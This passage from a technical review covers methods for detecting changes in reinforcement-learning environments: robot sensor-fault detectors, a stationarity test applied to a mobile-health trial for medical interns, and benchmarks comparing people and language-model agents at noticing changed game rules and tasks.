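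The noise was present from the start of each episode. At a random time, each noise value began to depend on the previous one or on the one before that, while the noise's strength stayed the same. A smudge on a camera lens has a similar effect, because it causes the same error in picture after picture.

DEXTER, the method that Nasvytis and colleagues propose for such faults, calculates hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings of each sensor. It scores them with an *isolation forest*, a set of random decision trees that measures how easily a few splits separate a new example from normal ones. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep the isolation forests but replace DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the previous ones:

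k = s · exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and the earlier ones, and s and σ are settings. Training DEEDEE took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

The table shows the average AUROC over the three noise levels and two patterns. Reacher is a simulated arm that has to touch a target.

| Detector | Cartpole, input | Cartpole, transition | Reacher, input | Reacher, transition |
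|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DEXTER | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| DEEDEE | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The input shift was easier to detect in five of the six comparisons. The exception was PEDM on Cartpole, where the two shifts differed more in detection delay than in AUROC. With CUSUM and a target of false alarms in 1 per cent of normal episodes, PEDM took 146 steps on average to detect the input shift and 58 to detect the transition shift. DEXTER took 17 and 26 steps, respectively. Which shift is easier to detect therefore depends partly on the detector.

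DEXTER and DEEDEE use only observations, which gives them an advantage with input shifts because the noise enters those observations directly. In the transition version, the noise first passes through the physics of the cart or arm, which may blur its pattern. The studies also compared early and late steps of the same episode, without a twin run. Nasvytis and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, which makes weak results look slightly better than they are.

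Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise although neither of its statistics measures correlation. The average of the ten readings may explain much of it. Ten independent noise values with a standard deviation of 1 largely cancel out, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.95, they hardly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.92. Unusually high and low averages therefore become more common. The distribution of each noise value stays the same, so a detector that checked only single values would miss this input shift.

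### The 2021 comparison

The strongest support for the claim comes from an older study, Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), which tested four sensor faults and four changes in dynamics, such as wind or stronger gravity, in each of seven environments. The policy received the corrupted readings, so it could respond to them. The detectors predicted each observation from earlier ones and used the prediction error as the score.

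| | Sensor faults | Changes in dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC in the seven environments | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Average delay in steps | 4.9 to 6.5 | 5.3 to 7.5 |
| Share of normal steps with an alarm | 9 to 18 per cent | 10 to 18 per cent |

Sensor faults had a higher average AUROC than changes in dynamics in every environment. The detection delays are much weaker evidence that sensor faults are easier to detect. On Cartpole, the reported delays were 6.5 steps for sensor faults and 6.8 for changes in dynamics, but 18 per cent of normal steps also triggered an alarm. Random alarms at that rate would have come after five to six steps on average.

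The faults also differed greatly in size. In Acrobot, one sensor fault multiplied readings by 10, while the gravity fault raised gravity from 9.8 to between 10 and 11. But size doesn't seem to fully explain why changes in dynamics were harder to detect, because they reduced reward more on average than the sensor faults did in all seven environments.

A likely reason is that a sensor fault does more harm the more the policy uses the sensor. A reading ten times too large is obvious, but the policy may hardly use it. A slight change in gravity can look like ordinary variation at each step, but its effect on the robot's path adds up over many steps.

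Together with the results on correlated noise, this supports the narrower claim that detectors that examine observations usually find input shifts more easily than other faults that reduce reward by about the same amount. Delayed readings are an exception, and Franzmeyer and colleagues have shown that an attacker can design input shifts that are hard to detect. These robot experiments also used only trained policies, so they don't show whether input shifts would be easier to detect for a robot that acts at random.

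### Comparing whole paths

A detector can also compare an episode's full path with an expected path. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* does this in a five-by-five maze where each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. The agent follows a fixed, optimal policy, and the detector records only the states the agent visits.

One of the measures, the *Levenshtein distance*, counts how many states must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one path into another. If the expected path is A, B, C, D and the agent's path is A, B, B, C, D, the distance is 1. The experiment altered the transition probabilities at random and compared 1,000 episodes before the change with 1,000 after it, so it did not measure detection delay.

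The average distance was 2.65 before the change. At four increasing levels of alteration it was 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73, and the difference was statistically significant each time. The distance doesn't grow steadily with the size of the change, partly because a random alteration can by chance push the agent towards the expected path. When two sets of episodes from the unchanged maze were compared, none of the measures gave a false alarm.

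The test for the smallest change overstates the evidence because it treats several overlapping stretches of each episode as independent. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, was 0.0003. If each episode counted only once and the spread stayed the same, the p-value would be about 0.16.

### Watching only the rewards

The simplest monitor uses only the rewards and checks whether they have fallen. For the faults that Danesh and Fern tested, this could reverse the order of difficulty, making changes in dynamics easier to detect than sensor faults. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average total reward fell from 2,678 to about 1,900 with sensor faults and to about 1,540 with changes in dynamics. The larger drop would probably have been easier to detect, though this also depends on how much the reward varies between episodes.

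A detector also needs the rewards to find a pure reward shift, as in the tree. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards, the scores of all fifteen detectors stayed exactly the same because none of them uses rewards. A CUSUM detector that did use them had an AUROC of 0.51 for the smallest change and 0.96 for the largest.

Total reward per episode is convenient to monitor, but it can waste much of the evidence, because rewards may vary widely at some points in an episode and hardly at all at others, and neighbouring rewards are often correlated. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use normal episodes to estimate the covariance matrix, which describes these variances and correlations. To test for a drop that is equally large throughout the episode, they weight each reward using the inverse of this matrix.

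Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a fault lowers both by 1. Their sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the drop is about 0.2 standard deviations. Greenberg and Mannor's weights are 1/100 for the first reward and 1 for the second. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005, so the drop is about one standard deviation. The evidence from each episode grows with the square of the drop in standard deviations, so the weighted test needs about one twenty-fifth as many episodes to reach the same certainty.

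Neither test reveals why the rewards fell, and both miss a fault that the controller fully compensates for.

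## Mobile health records: testing for change in data already collected

The robot detectors scored new data as the robots moved, but an analyst of a finished health trial has only the recorded data. If the trial's policy rarely sent a certain kind of message, the analyst can't send more. The changes the analyst can find therefore depend on what the trial tried.

*Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) develops a test for such records and applies it to a trial in which phone messages encouraged medical interns, doctors in their first year of training, to be more active. Li and colleagues suspected that the effect of the messages would change, because people who get prompts for months may stop noticing them or find them a burden.

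### The trial

*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which ran for 26 weeks from 30 June 2018 with 1,565 interns. A Fitbit measured each intern's steps and sleep, and the intern rated their mood in an app every day. Each week, the app randomly assigned each intern to mood messages, activity messages, sleep messages or no messages. On each day of a week with messages, it sent one with probability one half.

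Li and colleagues treat each week as one step of a reinforcement learning task. The action is 1 if the app assigned activity messages that week and 0 otherwise, so a week of sleep messages is coded the same as a week of no messages. The state consists of the intern's average steps in each of the previous two weeks, and average sleep and mood in the previous week. The reward is the average daily step count in the current week. The policy chose activity messages with probability one quarter, whatever the state. Because work schedules differ between specialties, Li and colleagues separately analysed 141 interns in emergency medicine, 211 in pediatrics and 125 in family practice.

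### The optimal Q-function

The *optimal Q-function* gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s now and the best available action every time after that:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q. Suppose an intern's Q is 82,000 steps with activity messages this week and 81,800 without. The messages are then worth sending because they add 200 steps.

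Li and colleagues prove a chain of implications for tasks with finitely many states and actions. If the transition probabilities and average rewards stay the same, so does the Q-function of every fixed policy. If all of those Q-functions stay the same, so does the optimal Q-function, and then so does the optimal policy, but the converses don't hold.

The test looks for changes in the optimal Q-function because the alternatives are harder. Testing the transitions would require modeling how all four state variables change together, whereas Q is a single number for each state and action. Testing the Q-function of every policy would require too many tests. If the optimal policy were tested directly, a tiny change in the estimates could change the best action, making it hard to estimate how much the result varies by chance.

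The optimal Q-function stays the same when the trial changes how it assigns messages. Li and colleagues explain in a 2022 version of the paper that it also stays the same when states occur more or less often. In principle, the test therefore avoids the false alarms that a learning agent causes by changing its policy.

### The test step by step

1. Take a stretch of the record, such as the last ten weeks, and a candidate change point inside it. Leave out candidates near either end, where one side would have too little data.
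2. Estimate Q separately from the data before and after the candidate, with a method called *fitted Q-iteration*. It starts with Q at zero everywhere and calculates r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) for every recorded week. It then fits a regression that predicts these values from the state and action, and repeats the process with the new Q.
3. Measure the gap between the two estimates and multiply it by √(k(n − k))/n, where k of the n weeks come before the candidate. This gives less weight to candidates near the ends, where the estimates are noisier.
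4. Repeat for every candidate and keep the largest result.
5. Use a *bootstrap*, a simulation based on the data, to find how large the result could be by chance.

Suppose activity messages were already the worse choice for every intern, and after week 4 of a ten-week period they become worse by another 400 steps. Q falls by 400 for messages and stays the same for no messages. Messages went out in a quarter of the weeks, so the average gap is 100 and the maximum gap is 400. Multiplying by the weight, √(4 × 6)/10 = 0.49, gives 49 for the average and 196 for the maximum.

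Li and colleagues offer a version of the test for each of these measures. A third version divides every gap by its standard error before taking the maximum, so that a badly estimated value for a rare action doesn't dominate. It detects more real changes but also more false ones. In most simulation settings, any two versions agreed more than 95 per cent of the time.

The bootstrap starts from the error in each recorded week, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). It multiplies each error by a new random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then calculates how large a difference these artificial errors would produce between the two Q-estimates. Li and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times. If 60 of the repeats give a larger difference than the real data, the p-value is 0.03, and a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the hypothesis that Q was constant.

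To find the most recent change, they test the last few weeks of data and then lengthen the stretch until the test detects a change. If it detects none in the last five weeks or the last six, but detects one in the last seven, they keep the last six and learn a policy from those alone. If it never detects a change, they use the whole record.

### Simulations in which an action's effect reverses

Li and colleagues first simulated 25 or 100 people for 100 steps, choosing each action by coin flip and introducing a change at step 50. In one setting, taking the action in state s added −1.5s to the reward before the change and +s after it. In another, it added −0.5s to the next state before the change and +0.5s after it. These reversals, like the swapped actions in the tree, are easiest to see when the record includes the actions. Two other settings made the same kinds of change gradually.

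The tests kept to their 5 per cent error rate in all four settings, although each rate was measured over only 100 runs, giving a margin of about four percentage points. Power, the probability of detecting a real change, rose with the number of people and the amount of data from before the change. Gradual changes were harder to detect when only five of the 55 steps came from before the change. The estimated change point was close to step 50 in most runs.

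Li and colleagues ran a second simulation to measure how using the test affected later reward. They followed 200 simulated people for another 200 steps, with a new reversal every 50 steps on average. After every 15 steps, they ran the test, learned a new policy from the data since the last detected change, and used it with some random actions mixed in. This earned much more than learning from all the data, and nearly always more than learning from a randomly chosen starting point. The largest differences in their plots are roughly half a point of reward per step when the action's effect was strong (worth 1.5 points in state 1), and less than a tenth of a point when it was 30 per cent as strong.

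Their method also generally earned more reward than MBCD, the detector with one model per task. They attribute this to the difficulty of modelling transitions. But they ran MBCD with a threshold that allows almost no false alarms, while their own test allowed 5 per cent, so MBCD's stricter threshold may explain part of the difference. The reversals, like the swapped rewards in the combination lock, were also a favourable case for any detector.

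A third simulation imitated the intern trial, with 100 interns, 50 weeks and a reversal at week 25. The test failed to control its error rate on data that began exactly at the change, because the first weeks still started from states that the old task had produced, which the test detected as another change. It worked properly on the last 20 weeks, so in a typical run the method discarded five weeks of valid data.

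The simulated messages were also unrealistically powerful. At the starting averages, a message raised the square root of the step count by 4.6 before the reversal and lowered it by 4.6 afterwards, while the random noise had a standard deviation of 1. In the real trial, NeCamp and colleagues estimated that a week of activity messages added 165 steps a day, a twentieth of a standard deviation, for an intern who had averaged 5,625 the week before. For an intern who had averaged 12,100, they estimated that the messages lowered the daily count by 60. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the test can detect a reversal of realistic size.

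### What the test found in the interns' data

Li and colleagues ran the test on the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how well each policy would do. The table gives the estimated daily steps with γ = 0.9.

| Specialty | Latest change found | Policy from data since the change | Policy from all data | Trial's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | week 16 | 8,237 | 8,108 | 7,824 |
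| Pediatrics | week 17 | 7,883 | 7,925 | 7,731 |
| Family practice | none | 8,063 | 8,063 | 7,968 |

Discarding the old data raised the step count in emergency medicine, by 129 steps a day here and by 168 with γ = 0.95. In pediatrics, it lowered the count by 42 and 112 steps a day, respectively. The p-values in pediatrics fell and then rose as the stretch of data grew longer, which suggests two changes, with the second undoing the first. If so, the data from before both changes were still valid, but a policy learned from six weeks of data didn't use them.

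No intern received any of the new policies, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error for the estimates. The estimates may also be too high. The best policy for emergency medicine is estimated to add 413 steps a day compared with the trial's own policy, but a week of messages added only 165, even for interns who had walked little. The effect would have to build up strongly from week to week to reach 413.

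The search adds some doubt about the change points themselves. It tests up to 14 stretches per specialty at the 5 per cent level. Fourteen independent tests would give at least one false rejection 51 per cent of the time. The actual rate is lower because the stretches overlap and Li and colleagues combine p-values conservatively, but it could still be well above 5 per cent.

NeCamp and colleagues analysed data from all 1,565 interns and found "no strong evidence" that the effects of the messages changed over time. The two findings are compatible because the optimal Q-function also depends on influences on step counts that are unrelated to the messages. Suppose interns start walking 500 fewer steps a day whether or not they get messages. With γ = 0.9, Q falls by 500/(1 − 0.9) = 5,000 for both actions, and the best action stays the same. Weeks 16 and 17 began in mid-October, so darker evenings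 or a new work rota could have caused a change like this.

A change in the messages' effect would have been hard to detect in these data. The emergency interns had about 210 activity weeks in the last six weeks of the tested period and about 560 before that. Weekly averages in the trial had a standard deviation of 3,285 steps. Even if accounting for an intern's state halved this figure, a comparison of the messages' effect before and after would have a standard error of about 150 steps, so a fall from +165 to −60 steps would be only 1.5 standard errors.

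### Two changes that the test misses

By design, the test does not detect changes that leave the optimal Q-function the same. Suppose an intern is either a morning walker or an evening walker, and both walk 8,200 steps a day in a week with messages and 8,000 in a week without. With γ = 0.9, Q is 82,000 for sending messages and 81,800 for not sending them, in both states. At first, a week of messages makes the intern a morning walker with probability 0.9, but later this probability falls to 0.5. This transition shift is as large as the one at the doorway in the flat, and a test of the transitions would gain evidence at a rate of 0.51 per week with messages. Q doesn't change, though, because both kinds of walker take the same number of steps.

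Ignoring this change does no harm if the only aim is to choose messages that maximize steps, but the change would matter to a researcher who wanted to know when interns exercise. Q can also stay the same because a loss and a gain cancel out. If messages add 90 fewer steps this week but raise the expected value of the next state by 100, the discounted gain of 0.9 × 100 = 90 offsets the loss.

The test can also miss an important change if the record contains no instances of the action it affects. NeCamp and colleagues suggest, subject to further trials, that an improved app would send activity messages only to interns who averaged fewer than 10,614 steps a day the week before. Suppose a hospital adopts this rule, and a very active intern, who therefore gets no messages, walks 12,000 steps a day. Messages would at first lower this to 11,940, but later, perhaps because somebody has rewritten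 them, would raise it to 12,300.

| | Q, no messages | Q, messages | Steps in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 120,000 | 119,940 | 12,000 |
| After the change | 122,700 | 123,000 | 12,000 |

The Q-values are calculated assuming that the intern stays active. Both Q-values change, and so does the best action, but the record stays the same. This is another dormant drift. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* prescribes targeted interventions for it, but an analyst with a finished record can't make any. The regression might still produce a value for messages to active interns by extrapolating from less active ones, but that value would come from the shape of the fitted curve, not from any active intern's response.

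Li and colleagues rule this case out with a coverage condition, which requires the data to include enough of the actions that the optimal policy would take. It serves much the same purpose as the reachability condition for the combination lock. The intern trial should meet it because every intern had a one-in-four chance of receiving activity messages each week. The hospital could meet it by still sending messages to active interns in 10 per cent of weeks. For as long as messages reduce daily steps by 60, this would lower the average by 6 steps a day.

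### Changes in the task or gaps in the state

Habituation may only look like a change in the task. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) attributes most apparent change in such data to parts of the state that nobody observes, such as how engaged or burdened a person feels. Suppose a message adds 200 steps if the person got few messages in the past month, and reduces steps by 100 if they got many. An analyst who leaves recent messages out of the state sees the effect fall during the first month, even though it stays the same function of recent messages throughout.

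The state Li and colleagues used doesn't include recent messages. But the trial sent messages at a steady rate, so habituation to recent messages should have levelled off long before October. Slower habituation could still explain a late change.

According to *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), recently deployed algorithms deal with the problem through hand-made features, such as the number of recent messages, and do not explicitly model how a person's responses develop. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) adds that an algorithm that adapts well sends some messages less often, so the record may hold too few of them to measure their effect.

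Other tests for recorded data differ in what must stay constant. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) tests whether the response to a given treatment in a given context has the same distribution at all times, even when the algorithm chose treatments based on earlier responses. Such a test could detect a change in the spread of step counts that left their average, and therefore Q, unchanged. *Variance component score test for multivariate change point detection* (2026) introduces a method for finding changes in several streams of mobile-health data at once. If an analyst applied such a test to steps and sleep without using the record of messages, they could mistake a change in the app's policy for a change in the person.

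### How health trials monitor their algorithms

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a team runs a learning algorithm, analyses the recorded data and then deploys a revised version. Tests for change in that data fit naturally between deployments. Monitoring algorithms while they run has had a different purpose.

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, report on two trials. Oralytics sent prompts about toothbrushing to 79 people for 70 days each, and MiWaves sent prompts to 122 young adults for 30 days each to help them use less cannabis. Automated checks and staff looked for crashes, missing or malformed data, unreasonable numbers of prompts, and prompt probabilities outside set limits. The problems they report include a full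 memory, lost database connections and a mix-up that gave some participants the treatment meant for others. The checks they describe tested whether the software worked, not whether people had begun to respond differently to the prompts.

Some of these safeguards would still help a later test for change. Limits on the prompt probabilities can keep both actions in the data. When the algorithm failed, the fallback often sent prompts with probability one half, which produces well-balanced data.

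Delivery faults can also look like a change in how people respond. In Oralytics, the software sent blank schedules to some participants even though the algorithm had worked correctly. If half the prompts in a record never reached anyone, the measured effect of prompting would be half its true size. The Oralytics team documented which participants and decisions the fault affected, so analysts can account for it.

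A reward can also lose its meaning during a trial. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure. Its app can send a notification when a participant arrives at a restaurant or grocery store, and the algorithm gets a reward if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. The algorithm updates its policy only twice, two and four months after a participant joins, partly because each person makes two to four such visits a week.

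Participants who have learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening the app. The reward then falls even though the trial is succeeding, and Gonzalez and colleagues expect the algorithm may send fewer notifications in response. A test on the recorded rewards could detect the fall, but it couldn't distinguish these participants from people who lost interest, because the trial doesn't measure what they choose to eat at each visit.

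## Small games whose rules change: people and language models as detectors

A player who suspects that a game's rules have changed can try any move to find out, whereas the analysts of the intern trial could only use data that someone else's policy had produced. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used such games to compare people with language models, which are programs that are trained on text and can choose moves when given the game's state in writing.

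The AutumnBench benchmark has 43 games on small grids of coloured cells, most of them 16 by 16. Some resemble arcade games, and others imitate things like growing plants. The player can press an arrow key, click on a cell, or wait for one step (a no-op). The player first explores without a goal or reward, resets the game whenever they like, and decides when to start the test. Each game has three tests, which makes 129 tasks. In one test, the player picks the missing part of a picture from six options, in another they produce a given pattern on the grid, and the third is change detection.

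In the change-detection test, the player gets a version of the game that has one different rule but behaves normally at first. When the player thinks the change has appeared, they press a button to report it, then look back through the frames and choose the one where it first appeared.

### When a change counts as visible

Each game is a short program made up of rules that apply when a condition on the state and the action holds. The altered version adds a condition of this kind, called a guard, g(s, a), and runs exactly like the original until the guard is true. The change time t* is the first step at which the player's observations become impossible under the old rules:

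t* = the smallest t for which P_old(o₀, …, oₜ | a₁, …, aₜ) = 0 and P_old(o₀, …, oₜ₋₁ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) > 0

This definition depends on the player's actions, so two players of the same game can have different change times. If a player never makes the guard true, there is no change time for that player, and the change is dormant for them.

The definition excludes many changes in the earlier cases. The worn wheels at the doorway would never have a change time, because good wheels could also fail ten times in a row, though this is unlikely. The changes in AutumnBench are more like the missing reward at leaf A, because a player who knows the old rules and triggers the change doesn't need to accumulate evidence to detect it.

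If the player chooses frame t, the score is

- 0 if t < t* − 1
- 1 if t = t* − 1 or t = t*
- 1.377/(1 − x · e⁻ˣ) − 1.178 if t > t*, where x = t/t*

A player whose change time is step 4 scores 0.71 for choosing frame 8 and 0.44 for frame 12. The score never falls below about 0.20, however late the frame. It depends only on the chosen frame, not on when the player pressed the button. Someone who triggers the change at step 4 and notices it at step 50 can still look back, choose frame 4 and score 1. The benchmark therefore measures how well a player locates a change, not how quickly the player detects it.

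### One game, two players

Warrier and colleagues illustrate their programming language with a treasure hunt on a five-by-five grid. The arrow keys move a grey probe, and a blue bar in the top row shows roughly how far the probe is from the nearest treasure. The bar's length varies at random by up to one cell either way. Clicking on a hidden treasure reveals it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that pressing right in the bottom row of the altered version moves the probe up instead. The guard is true when the probe is in row 5 and the player presses right. Ada and Ben have both explored the original game and now take the test.

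| Step | Ada presses | Ada's probe | Ben presses | Ben's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | column 1, row 2 | – | column 1, row 2 |
| 1 | down | column 1, row 3 | right | column 2, row 2 |
| 2 | down | column 1, row 4 | down | column 2, row 3 |
| 3 | down | column 1, row 5 | right | column 3, row 3 |
| 4 | right | column 1, row 4 | down | column 3, row 4 |

Under the old rules, Ada's probe would have moved to column 2, row 5, so her change time is step 4. Ben has no change time because everything he has seen fits the old rules. That would still be true if he played this way for an hour, or if he went down to the bottom row and pressed only left.

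Ben scores zero if he reports nothing or mistakes a random jump in the blue bar for the change. Ada can also fail if she never pressed right in the bottom row while exploring, because she may then see the probe jump up at step 4 and assume that it always did.

### How people and models scored

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online. Each person did five tasks of one type, and 20 people attempted each task. Each model attempted each task once. The first version of the study tested three models, and a later version added others, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026. The table gives scores in per cent.

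| Model | Change detection | Missing part of a picture | Reaching a pattern | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 | 15.7 |

People scored 90.2 per cent overall and did better than the models on all three types of task. Opus 4.6 was no better than the older models at detecting changes, though it was far ahead of them on the other two types of task. Its score on change detection differs from o3's by about one game in 43. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so current ones may do better.

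The comparison favours people because the human score for each task is the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts. If five people solve a task and fifteen fail, the human score is 1. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure to represent an engaged person, because some online participants make little effort. But a model that solved every task a quarter of the time would score about 25 per cent on single attempts and much higher by the human measure. Running each model 20 times and scoring it the same way would make the comparison fair.

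The models' scores on change detection are also less impressive than they look, because a player could beat three of the six models without knowing the rules. Warrier and colleagues ran a random policy that chose equally often between the four arrow keys, a no-op and a click on a random cell. It triggered the change within 1,000 steps with an average probability of 0.80, always doing so in 24 games and never in two. Since any late frame earns about 0.20, a player that acted at random for 1,000 steps and then chose the last frame would score at least 16 per cent.

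Another comparison tested the opposite combination, perfect knowledge and random actions. A program with access to the code of both versions ran the same random actions in each and reported the first step at which the grids differed. It did significantly worse than people. In some games, random actions were unlikely to trigger the change. In others, events happen by chance, so two runs can differ even if the rules are the same.

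### How people and models explored

The version of *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 attributes the gap between people and models to differences in how they explore and how they update their beliefs.

People reset every game at least once while exploring. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 games, while the other models never reset only three to eight. People also used resets in a more orderly way. If a player presses down, down, right, then resets and presses down, down, left, the first two actions match, so any difference in the result probably comes from the last key. Warrier and colleagues measured this overlap between the actions just before and just after each reset. It averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

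Models also rarely chose to wait. Part of the difference from people may come from the interface, since the game ran in real time for people and counted every pause as a no-op. But never waiting can be a serious mistake. In one game, a blue cell moves by itself. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed left, saw the cell go right, and concluded after a few more tries that the left key moves it right and the other arrow keys move it left. A no-op would have shown that the cell moves without any key, but the model didn't try one. The task here was picture prediction, but in a change-detection task, a player with the same belief could raise a false alarm the first time the cell went left after a press of the left key.

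People also triggered more of the rules during exploration, an average of 92.5 per cent of each game's conditional rules, compared with 69 to 83 per cent for the models. A player who has never seen a rule at work can't recognize that it has changed. Four of the five models in this analysis scored significantly higher in games where they had triggered more of the rules, although this could also be because some games were easier. The share of rules triggered explains the differences between models less well, since Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest share of the five but one of the lowest scores on change detection.

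### Not triggered, or triggered and missed?

AutumnBench gives the same score of zero to a model that never made the guard true, one that triggered the change but overlooked it, and one that raised a false alarm. The random policy's results show that most changes are easy to trigger given enough time, but that policy needed 295 steps on average, and models may give up much sooner.

There is some indirect evidence that models stop early. By the end of a test, Claude 4 Sonnet's record of the whole game, including exploration, averaged about 13,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. If each cell takes at least two tokens, a 16-by-16 grid takes more than 500, so the record could hold at most about 25 grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro's record was nearly as short, and both models scored low on change detection. The records of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were three to five times as long, and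 both models scored above 20 per cent. But Qwen3-235B had a long record and the lowest score of all, so stopping early can't fully explain the low scores.

The simulator already evaluates the guard at every step, so the missing information would be easy to collect. For each run, researchers could record whether the guard became true and, if it did, whether the player reported a change afterwards.

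### Agents that run into the change

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, do separate the two failures. They studied language-model agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. For each task, they identified a condition that successful runs had relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. They then changed that condition without telling the agent, and kept the altered task only if the old solution failed and a new one worked. This is a transition shift, because the same command now has a different effect.

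The agents interacted with the altered part in 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of runs, so failure to encounter the change explains little of their performance. Another language model then read each run step by step and judged how far the agent got. The table compares two agents on the same 140 tasks, with results given as percentages of runs.

| | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something was different | 80.6 | 80.0 |
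| Worked out what it was | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Changed its approach | 77.5 | 47.1 |
| Completed the altered task | 74.5 | 35.5 |
| Completed the original task | 97.0 | 71.9 |

In roughly a tenth to a fifth of runs, these agents encountered the change but didn't recognize it. They differed more in what they did after recognizing it. Grok-4.20 recognized a change as often as GPT-5.5 but worked out the cause much less often. Agents that adapted poorly tended to repeat commands that had already failed. When the instructions described the change in advance, the seven models tested recovered an average of 71.7 per cent of their lost performance.

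Training on altered tasks also helps. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36 to 57 per cent on the original versions of the test tasks, but only from 7 to 11 per cent on the altered versions. When half of the training tasks were altered, the model completed 28 per cent of the altered test tasks and did about as well as before on the originals.

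The researchers put these changes on the route that a successful agent takes, so nearly every agent encountered them. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would find a change that its usual commands don't reveal.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives agents tools with obscured meanings. Some tools fail at random and some change how they work, so one failure is weaker evidence that a tool has changed. To tell the two apart, an agent needs to weigh repeated failures, as CUSUM does at the doorway, instead of abandoning a tool after the first.

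### Agents that know they are doing worse

In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents handle a series of cases, for example in finance or healthcare, and choose one of four responses to each, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines how many points each response earns. At some point the rule changes regardless of what the agent does, so the triggering problem doesn't arise. One factor that mattered stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect. This is a reward shift, and an agent that keeps following the old rule soon earns less.

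The agent can see its points but no longer sees the cases that earned them, so it can tell from the drop that something is wrong but not what. To find out, it can probe by making up cases and seeing what each response would earn. The researchers ask the agent before the change and again at the end which factors matter and in which direction. The recognition score compares the differences between its two answers with the real changes, and falls if the agent misses a change or reports one that didn't happen. The table shows five of the eight models.

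| Model | Different probes | Probes repeated after the change | Recognition score, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 10.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 113 | 16.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 0.7 | 10.0 |

Repeating an old probe is a direct test for a change, since any difference in the points must come from the rule. Among the models that recognized changes reasonably often, recognition was better in episodes with more repeated probes. But DeepSeek's model repeated the most probes and ranked only third. Forcing agents to probe more raised the number of different probes by more than half, but accuracy fell by 2 points on average. When agents could still see their past cases, accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents probably choose uninformative probes, although they didn't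 measure probe quality directly.

In 36.3 per cent of the episodes where a comparison was possible, the agent described the same rule before and after the change. Some of these agents may not have detected any change. Others may never have identified the factors that changed, and so had nothing to correct, because agents tended to report correct but incomplete rules. The agents also found it easier to detect that a new factor mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect. They identified only the replacement in 17.7 per cent of episodes, and only the reversal in 4.1 per cent.
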